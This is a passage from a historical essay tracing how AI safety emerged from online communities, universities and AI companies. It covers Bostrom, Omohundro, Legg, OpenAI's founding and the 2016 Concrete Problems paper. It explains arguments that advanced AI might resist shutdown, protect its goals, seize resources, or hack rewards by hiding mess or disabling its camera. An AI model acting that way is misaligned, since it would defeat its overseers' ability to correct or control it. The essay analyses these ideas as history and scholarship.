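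Tallinn looked for bugs in arguments as he would in a computer program, and if he could not find one he gave the argument some probability. He credited his years of programming with teaching him to notice when someone relied on a metaphor that no machine could follow. That experience also let him judge what he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute" by their reasoning instead of their credentials. In December 2010 he and Edwin Evans offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000.

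He recalled all this about a decade later, when he also took slower and messier dangers seriously and said he missed the days of "one fairly crisp idea". But his account is good evidence that blog posts alone could persuade a capable stranger. His reputation also gave the argument credibility it needed. By his account, the philosopher Huw Price had heard the argument many times but took it seriously only when someone with a practical record in software did.

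### A small group outside the universities

The communities' influence is surprising given how small the Singularity Institute was. In May 2004 the institute used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, to seek major donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky had never attended college. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer lists him among smart people who believe things he finds preposterous.

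Some AI researchers read Yudkowsky's work, and they did not always agree with it. When Yudkowsky (2008) published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that making AI Friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to build AGI before its competitors. Yudkowsky replied that making AI Friendly was the same problem as building AGI, with many of the possible designs ruled out as unstable. Legg answered that this only made the task harder, and that Yudkowsky's group was still one small group among many.

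Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, was a more awkward critic because he came from inside the institute. He became its director of research in 2007, although his work there was limited to an open-source AGI project, and he stepped down in 2010. That year, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he agreed that AGI might be an existential risk, but did not accept that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably rapidly surpass human ability and end in disaster. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself in order to criticise it. His complaint has some force, since the argument was scattered over hundreds of blog posts and emails, and a journal editor would have required someone to set it out in one place.

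Defenders of this account can answer that the ideas were reaching academic readers anyway. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the 2008 academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In December 2009, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned Friendly AI for the first time and cited him. The communities also kept people involved for years. Shulman, a gatekeeper in 2005, wrote as a guest in the 2008 debate. Michael Anissimov, whom Worley calls an SL4 "longtimer", was working for the institute in 2004 and again in 2009.

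The lists were cohesive enough by about 2001 to meet that part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of a field, but they had very few researchers. Worley recalls that most members could not help, which suggests that one or two people did the work and the rest were an audience. This was still closer to a field than the situation in 1970, when Good had neither an audience nor colleagues.

The claim that Yudkowsky's circle saw the danger first is a weaker part of the account. In the 1998 exchange, it was Bostrom who said that a superintelligence need not be moral and that people should take precautions. He said so on the Extropians list, but he was already publishing on superintelligence in a journal.

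## The view that the field began in universities, 1997–2016

Goertzel had to piece together the Singularity Institute's central argument himself before he could criticise it. People who date the field from universities see this as a basic failing of the online communities. They think a field begins when someone sets out its claims in papers, with definitions and premises, so that a stranger who disagrees can identify the faulty step and publish a reply. Members of a mailing list rarely need to spell out their arguments this way, because they already know roughly what the others mean.

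According to Burden and colleagues, researchers in the 2000s used decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, to picture an advanced AI as an agent that takes whatever action it expects to serve its goals best. They could then ask what such an agent would do to the people around it. Bostrom is the main figure in the academic account because he did this work at universities.

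### Bostrom's early papers

Bostrom was a graduate student at the London School of Economics when he wrote version 1.1 of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (December 1997). He wanted to know when computers would match the human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections that carry about 100 signals a second, and he allowed five bits per signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain.

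The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough for programmers to copy the brain's basic principles.

Good had also guessed at dates, but Bostrom explained how he reached his, so readers could check his reasoning. Bostrom noted in a postscript that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure by October 2005. No great breakthrough in general AI had come with it. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case *for* superintelligence by 2033, which he thought was less than 50% likely.

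Bostrom discussed danger in only one paragraph of this paper, where he asked whether anything might stop people from building superintelligence. He wrote that politicians might object if they saw it as a threat to human survival. He thought people would probably build it anyway, even without a guarantee that it was harmless.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom turned to danger as a subject. The paper introduced a definition of existential risk and a list that put AI beside nuclear war and asteroids. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, very roughly by probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just above engineered viruses. Ahead of it were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, and it was specific enough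 for readers to dispute particular entries. He also argued that people were likely to handle such risks badly, because they had learned to live with car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction.

The definition also drew criticism. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, noted that Bostrom defines the term in two ways. The first definition covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second, in the form Bostrom used in 2008, covers disasters that are "terminal" for all later generations, meaning that they kill those generations or cripple their chance of living as they would wish. A comfortable world that never reached most of its potential would meet the first definition, but it might not meet the second if its people wanted nothing more.

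In 2003 Bostrom published what became the best-known example in the literature. In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory.

### An institute with other things to do

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Most of what follows comes from Sandberg's oral history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was a researcher at the institute and warns that the history is neither complete nor unbiased.

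In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Staff felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in funding. They produced 40 journal papers in under two years, but few people reading the list would have guessed that the institute would become famous for AI.

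The institute's members had talked about AI risk for years, but according to Sandberg, it was not yet a core part of their academic research when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew too large. The institute held its first conference specifically about AI in January 2011. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

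A count of university jobs in AI safety should probably start in 2011, a decade after Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. The year 2005 is a poor date for the start of academic work on AI risk, just as 2000 is a poor date for when the Singularity Institute began to focus on AI's dangers.

Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and the astrophysicist Martin Rees, and the Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Rees's involvement is surprising because in his book *Our Final Century* (2003) he had placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe, as Burden and colleagues recall, and had compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. But he could think such predictions were overconfident and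 still want the risk studied.

### Why almost any goal might be dangerous

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up what Good had left out, the machine's goal. He argued that to a large extent the goal doesn't matter, because very different goals give a system the same intermediate aims. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI system will have a goal and will choose the actions that it expects to achieve that goal.
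2. It will understand its own situation well enough to foresee what happens if someone switches it off, changes its goal or gives it more resources.
3. For almost any goal, a system that someone has switched off or reprogrammed is less likely to achieve it, and a system with more resources is more likely to.
4. So, unless its designers prevent it, the system will have reasons to protect itself, to keep its goal as it is and to acquire resources.

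Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but his argument doesn't assume that AI systems have a survival instinct. A chess program with enough understanding of the world would avoid being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged. He thought such systems would also try to improve themselves and to behave more rationally.

An off switch is the obvious remedy, and later researchers studied how much value a system should place on letting people use it. Burden and colleagues summarise a 2015 paper on this question by Nate Soares and others. A system that places too little value on being shut down will resist it, while one that places too much will behave badly enough to make people press the button. If designers make the system exactly indifferent, it has a reason to gamble, because it can force a shutdown without losing anything whenever a gamble goes badly.

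The first of Omohundro's premises is the easiest to doubt. People are the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, but they lose their tempers and make poor decisions, and, as Burden and colleagues point out, they do not obviously maximise anything. So human-level intelligence does not require single-minded pursuit of a goal, although nobody knows whether the same is true of superintelligence. In 2019 Eric Drexler, by then at the Oxford institute, added that for many purposes we don't need an AI that acts like an agent with goals, because a large collection of narrower services might be enough.

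The objection weakens the argument but does not refute it. Muddled, emotional people also try to stay alive and generally prefer more money to less, so a system with only loosely held goals could have mild versions of the same drives, though it is much less clear that such a system would turn the planet into paperclips.

### Two groups of experts, 2008–2009

In July 2008 the Oxford institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks. AI was one topic among several, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. The organisers handed participants an informal survey asking for the probability of various disasters before 2100. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported these median answers for human extinction:

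| Cause | Median probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| An engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| A natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 19% |

The respondents were mainly academics who studied particular catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered. They advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are also likely to worry about it more than most people do.

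The median estimate for engineered pandemics fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction, but for AI it was 5% for both. The respondents seem to have thought that if AI killed a billion people, it would kill everyone, which is how Bostrom and Yudkowsky described it.

AI researchers were more sceptical. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, and in 2008 set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had known Good and was struck that outsiders now studied Good's paper with such reverence. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic research in 1975.

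The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian later interviewed several of those involved. He reports in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) that most of them doubted an intelligence explosion would happen. They asked whether software could rewrite itself extensively without breaking, and whether a machine could become much cleverer without slowly gathering experience. They wanted more technical work before anyone evaluated the danger, and thought nearer-term problems deserved more attention in the meantime. Some worried that the meeting itself would cause needless alarm. Bart Selman, who co-organised the panel, described the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

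David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was less comfortable. He told Khatchadourian that he would not claim to be 99% certain of fifty years of safety. He presumably put the risk at 1% or more, which isn't very far from the Oxford median. But these recollections date from 2015, when AI had advanced a good deal and doubt about safety had become easier to admit.

### *Superintelligence*

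Bostrom's chapter on AI grew so long that he eventually moved it into a new file, and it became *Superintelligence* (2014). Khatchadourian thinks the book was never meant to be deeply original, and that it contributed by bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins. That seems right, and on the academic account it counts in the book's favour.

Two claims from a 2012 paper by Bostrom support much of the case. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. It contradicts Yudkowsky's 1997 claim that a mind clever enough to discover what is right would also do it. The instrumental convergence thesis is a more general version of Omohundro's argument. If both are true, greater intelligence won't make a system kinder, and most goals will give it reasons to compete with people for resources.

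The book also lists ways that advanced AI could go wrong. John Danaher's 2014 summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes three that Bostrom considers especially bad. A system might achieve its goal in a way its programmers would hate ("perverse instantiation"), turn more and more of the world into equipment for achieving it ("infrastructure profusion"), or mistreat conscious minds it creates inside itself ("mind crime").

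Giving an AI system a modest goal doesn't obviously make it safer. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a system that has to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. The system can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Each recount makes it slightly more confident, so it has a reason to keep counting and eventually to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

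The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, although many AI researchers thought little of it. It also drew the kind of reply that proponents of the academic account value. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepted that nobody knew how to solve some of the problems advanced AI would bring. But he distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't, and argued that the threat of superintelligence doesn't justify delaying AI. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Bostrom feared that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one, in which case a solution could come too late.

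### When did Stuart Russell become concerned?

Stuart Russell matters to this account because, as a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, he was harder to dismiss than a philosopher or a blogger. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, raised the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. The third edition, in 2009, cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI.

Neither passage shows that Russell was worried. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that by 2013 he had become convinced that the issue might be the most important question facing humanity. He began to speak about it that year, including on a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether it can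 be controlled at all. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

Russell had therefore raised the question about eighteen years before he was convinced that it was urgent. Once convinced, he spoke out almost immediately. Dating his concern from the 2014 article would put it only about a year late, but dating it from the textbook would put it nearly two decades too early.

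*Superintelligence* can't have prompted the article, because the book came out a few months later. Bostrom's circle may still have influenced Russell. People at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference had read an early manuscript of the book, and in September 2013 Russell gave the keynote at another conference the institute hosted, according to Sandberg.

By 2015 Stuart Russell was telling other AI researchers a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that a missing breakthrough can arrive overnight, so it was not very reassuring that AI still needed several.

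### The professors were on the mailing list

It is hard to argue that universities were a separate origin. Bostrom joined the Extropians' discussions in 1996, before any of the papers described here. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he thanked Hanson and Sandberg, who both wrote on the Extropians' list. In *Existential Risks* he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for more on badly programmed superintelligence.

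The academic and online communities overlapped even in peer review. Bostrom was at Yale when *Existential Risks* appeared, and Oxford's repository records it as a peer-reviewed article. But it appeared in a journal that Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. The next editor, Robin Hanson, asked members of the Extropians email list with relevant expertise to volunteer as reviewers, and said he hoped to earn a reputation for academic quality (Hanson, 1998, *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*). The journal later reported accepting about a fifth of submissions, so the reviewing wasn't a formality. Still, at least some of the reviewers probably came from the same few hundred people who were already discussing these ideas by email.

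Influence also ran the other way. Sandberg counts *Overcoming Bias* among the Oxford institute's outreach efforts. Armstrong, of Oxford, and Yudkowsky both helped write the 2015 paper on off switches, which appeared at a workshop of the AAAI, whose panel had been so doubtful six years earlier.

The universities gave the field credibility with outsiders. The Singularity Institute had made the argument first, but Oxford could get Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, to speak to an audience of academics in 2011, and Russell to do the same in 2013. These conferences were close to what I. J. Good had asked for, an association to discuss the dangers.

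### How much did outsiders check?

If a field begins when others can criticise its claims, it matters who those others were. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that the argument over AI risk had mostly taken place on blogs and in the popular press. A decade later, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer, made a similar complaint at greater length. Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the research the article criticised.

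According to Transformer, safety researchers formed a separate community whose members train, fund and read one another, and often publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. The AI researcher David Krueger asked some of them why they avoided the usual machine-learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, or that they were too busy. Defenders reply that reviewers are overworked and that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in modern AI. That excuse is weaker for the 2000s, when AI was moving slowly, though Yudkowsky would probably have disagreed, since he had planned to build a self-improving AI by 2010.

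The complaint is about half right for the period up to 2016. Bostrom's 2012 paper and another from his institute, on confining an AI to answering questions, appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. But the people who built AI systems were missing from the conversation. Sandberg says that the institute's members began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. They did so only as the work expanded in the 2010s.

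It is less certain that outside review would have changed the ideas much. One unsupported claim that Transformer finds on LessWrong is that AIs will be rational agents. Bostrom made much the same assumption in his academic work, as did many AI researchers, who had good mathematical reasons to model their systems that way.

Review also had drawbacks, as the Oxford institute's early years of writing about human enhancement show. They grew worse later, when the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money from 2020. Sandberg's colleagues joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it once took to get access to a small grant that everyone had already approved. The Oxford Times quoted Bostrom, who blamed "a pressure to conform" in a faculty of philosophers to which most of his researchers did not belong. Both complaints come from the side that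 lost the dispute. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and by then AI companies and non-profits, which had more money and moved faster, were doing a growing share of the research.

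## The view that the field began in AI companies and laboratories, 1999–2019

By the time Bostrom's institute closed, AI companies had been hiring safety researchers for about ten years. People who date the field from those companies argue that a philosopher can show that a machine might resist being switched off, but only someone with access to the machine can find out whether it does, and only its makers can change the design. On this view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did useful preparation, but the field began when people who build AI took up the problem.

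Awkwardly, people in AI companies and laboratories took up the concern while building the technology that worried them. Founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI, the two most important companies in this account, had publicly warned about AI before they set up companies to create it.

### Shane Legg before DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was thinking about AGI long before he had a company to promote. Around 2000 he was a software engineer at a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research and one of its critics. Legg formed a forecast after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

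In Patel's October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explained how he had reached his forecast. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for decades. This would make learning methods that could use all of it increasingly valuable, so somebody would probably find them. In the 2020s people would be able to train a machine on more data than a human takes in over a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to AGI. He put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%, and he gave the same figure in 2023. The forecast leaves open whether AGI will be dangerous, so a person could hold it cheerfully, as Kurzweil did.

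According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. In 2002, he had come up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he and Goertzel then popularised. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but Legg thought of it independently.

In his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), Legg studied ideal agents that learn to do well in environments they know nothing about. He wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine, and arrived at this one:

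Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum over all computable environments is the agent's intelligence, Υ. Nobody can calculate this number exactly, and Legg told Patel that it also depends on an arbitrary choice of computer for measuring the programs.

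Under this definition, an agent scores highly by earning reward, whatever the reward is for. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent without sharing any human goals, an idea close to what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. Legg ended his doctoral thesis by discussing the wider implications of superintelligent machines, and the work won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute.

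On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg's last slide described the early 2020s. Desktop computers would be very powerful, and researchers would have good algorithms for many-layered neural networks and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers, but there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

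Legg's concern is harder to date. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety "well before DeepMind", but he did not give a year. He also recalled discussing it on and off with Dario Amodei, a later co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whom he has known since about 2005. The Halloween talk is therefore only the latest plausible date for his conviction, and some year between 2001 and 2008 is more likely. When he entered the field depends on what counts as working on the problem. He was studying superintelligence from 2003, but mostly how to define it and what it could do in theory.

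### Legg's estimates in 2011

In 2011 a member of LessWrong emailed questions about AI risk to several experts. In reply, Legg, by then DeepMind's chief scientist, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

The next question was how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the time allowed. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that somebody had already built the AI badly, so his overall estimate must have been lower, unless he thought bad AI was certain. People sometimes quote such figures as a forecast of doom without mentioning that assumption. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

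Unlike Yudkowsky, who pictured a machine that suddenly rewrites itself, Legg thought the human team that understood the first AGI would probably scale it up well past human level, and that the machine would start improving itself after that. This self-improvement might be very fast, or might be impossible because each gain in intelligence would need far more computing than the last.

He was also doubtful about making AI provably safe before building it, and called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. He wanted much more money for the problem but thought culture was the bigger obstacle, because the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected AGI in their own lifetimes. But he worried that by the time mainstream researchers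 took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

### Why found DeepMind?

Legg's reasons for helping to found a company to build AGI, despite these views, appear in a blog post from 2009, before the company existed. He thought the Singularity Institute was betting everything on one tightly constrained design, which would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would, like a venture capital firm, back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. In an undated comment on LessWrong, Legg summed up his aim as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

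Together with his Halloween talk and the 2011 interview, this amounts to an argument for taking part:

1. Many groups will try to build AGI, whether or not worried people join them.
2. The first powerful AGI will probably matter far more than later ones.
3. Nobody can make an AGI safe without knowing roughly how it works.
4. So people who care about safety should be in, or close to, the team that gets there first.

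The weakness in this reasoning is that several teams can follow it at once. Each new team makes the first premise more true and leaves the others less time to work on safety.

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman. According to TIME, its mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. The mission did not mention danger, but Legg used to raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, and many found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, said that talking to him made her worry about her children's future.

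DeepMind did little safety research at first. Legg told Patel that it "always had an AGI safety group", but also that it made its first safety hire in about 2013. That person had already published on AGI safety, but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up other research would hurt his career. So for the first three years or so, the group was presumably Legg and anyone else who was interested. Legg also accepted that DeepMind had sped up progress in AI, though he thought much of that progress would have happened soon anyway.

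Hassabis may have had a plan for this. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, described it in April 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. The company would build a comfortable lead, then at some point stop and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI and then other companies appeared, because people and ideas move between companies and nobody gets far ahead. This is an investor's recollection of someone else's strategy, but the strategy fits Legg's reasoning closely.

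### Why found OpenAI?

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued more fully in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (Altman, 2015). He thought a disaster such as an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. His reason for concern was much the same as Omohundro's, that most goals take resources, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also wrote that, as a student in an AI laboratory at Stanford, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

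On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. A court case later made the exchange public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

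This is the same argument Legg made, except that DeepMind is now among those it would be dangerous to leave in charge. In a second email that June, Altman said the mission would be to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because the safest future seemed to be one in which many people had the technology.

OpenAI (2015) was milder in public when the company launched on 11 December. Its announcement said that human-level AI could greatly benefit society and could also do damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly", but it did not mention extinction. Donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. For comparison, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) had estimated in August that MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million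 a year.

OpenAI's founders feared both that one company or person would control AGI and that AGI would escape everyone's control. Sharing the technology widely helps with the first danger but worsens the second, because it gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made this objection within a week of OpenAI's launch. It imagines a world whose intellectual and financial elites, to stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons, send every household on Earth instructions for a cheap bomb. The bombs go off if anyone builds them slightly wrong, and they destroy both hemispheres within a week.

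The private emails suggest that the fear of a monopoly mattered more in practice. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman during a dispute over who would run the company. They said OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They were worried that Musk might create one, as Musk was worried that Hassabis might. But they also said that AI experts who dismissed safety because they didn't really believe they would build AGI were wrong to do so. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman later listed AGI that pursues badly specified goals first among the company's concerns, ahead of malicious people.

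Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of a conversation he had with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and at the trial in April 2026 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans.

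The conversation may well have happened, but Musk described it a decade later, in support of a $150 billion claim that the jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails and posts from 2014 and 2015 are better evidence. They show that Musk and Altman were both worried about AI before they founded OpenAI, and that Altman, at least, also wanted to beat Google.

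### Montreal, 2013–2015

The founders of these companies were unusual among people who worked on AI. David Krueger, now a prominent campaigner on AI risk, has described what it was like to raise the subject in an ordinary research group. As an undergraduate from 2007, he met a fan of Kurzweil and read some of the arguments online, but he thought human-level AI was probably a century away. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had just won a major image-recognition contest with deep learning. He revised his estimate to a couple of decades and decided he had to join a deep-learning group. As far as he knows, he was the second person, after Owain Evans, to go into AI largely out of concern about human extinction.

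In 2013, Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, in one of the best groups in the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the group's leaders, supervised him. Krueger expected to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. Over drinks, a colleague asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were mad. He admits he does not remember the conversation very well.

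In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed it, as did Musk, Stephen Hawking and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The letter mentioned avoiding "pitfalls" but not extinction. But an attached document on research priorities warned, as Omohundro had, that a system might avoid being switched off.

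By then, respected people in AI were willing to sign a call for safety research. Its wording was so mild that the signatures don't reveal how many of them feared a catastrophe.

Bengio had appeared on Radio-Canada to play down the alarm that followed *Superintelligence*. He sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the priorities document lacked urgency, perhaps to win wider support. He also told the list that the study of these risks was becoming a reputable scientific field. The thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

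Krueger is hardly neutral, and he told the story many years later. But he reproduced his original email, so his position in 2015 is well established. His account also shows the letter's effect on one leading laboratory, where hardly anyone had discussed the risk before and the head of the group was now arguing about it with a student. Bengio soon moved from dismissing the concern to calling it valid but less pressing than other problems, and in December he was one of OpenAI's advisers. He did not become an outspoken advocate until 2023.

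### Why most researchers were not worried

Bengio told Krueger that the alarm came from people reading too much science fiction, and pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. The whale example shows that size alone does not produce intelligence, but it has little bearing on machines whose designers are selecting for intelligence.

Andrew Ng, another leading machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known objection when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is very remote and that people can safely wait until it is closer. The first claim was a reasonable opinion in 2015 but not a settled fact, since Legg had been giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The second is true of overpopulation, which would build up slowly and visibly. But Altman had suggested that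 AI progress could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", and Ng's comparison doesn't account for that possibility.

Others made the stronger objection that there was nothing useful to do yet. Legg had partly accepted this in 2011, when he said that safety and design were a chicken-and-egg problem. Some researchers also said that talk of extinction distracted people from harm that AI was already doing, for example through biased systems.

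The sceptics also had less respectable reasons. Krueger recalls that his colleagues dismissed *Superintelligence* as philosophy and Stuart Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI. He suspects that deep-learning researchers, after years as underdogs, did not want to hear that their success might be bad news. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that their conclusion was wrong.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

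In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered an answer to the objection that there was nothing useful to do. They were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, and their paper was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It concerns accidents, meaning harm that a system does because people designed it badly. The authors illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

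- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from limited feedback which things to throw away and when to ask.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
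- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Wiener had already raised some of these worries. His 1960 example of a bottle factory was a case of reward hacking, and he explained that oversight becomes difficult because machines can act faster than people can follow. But he had only examples, while a graduate student in 2016 could build a small simulated robot, observe it exploiting flaws in its reward function, and publish a method that reduced the problem.

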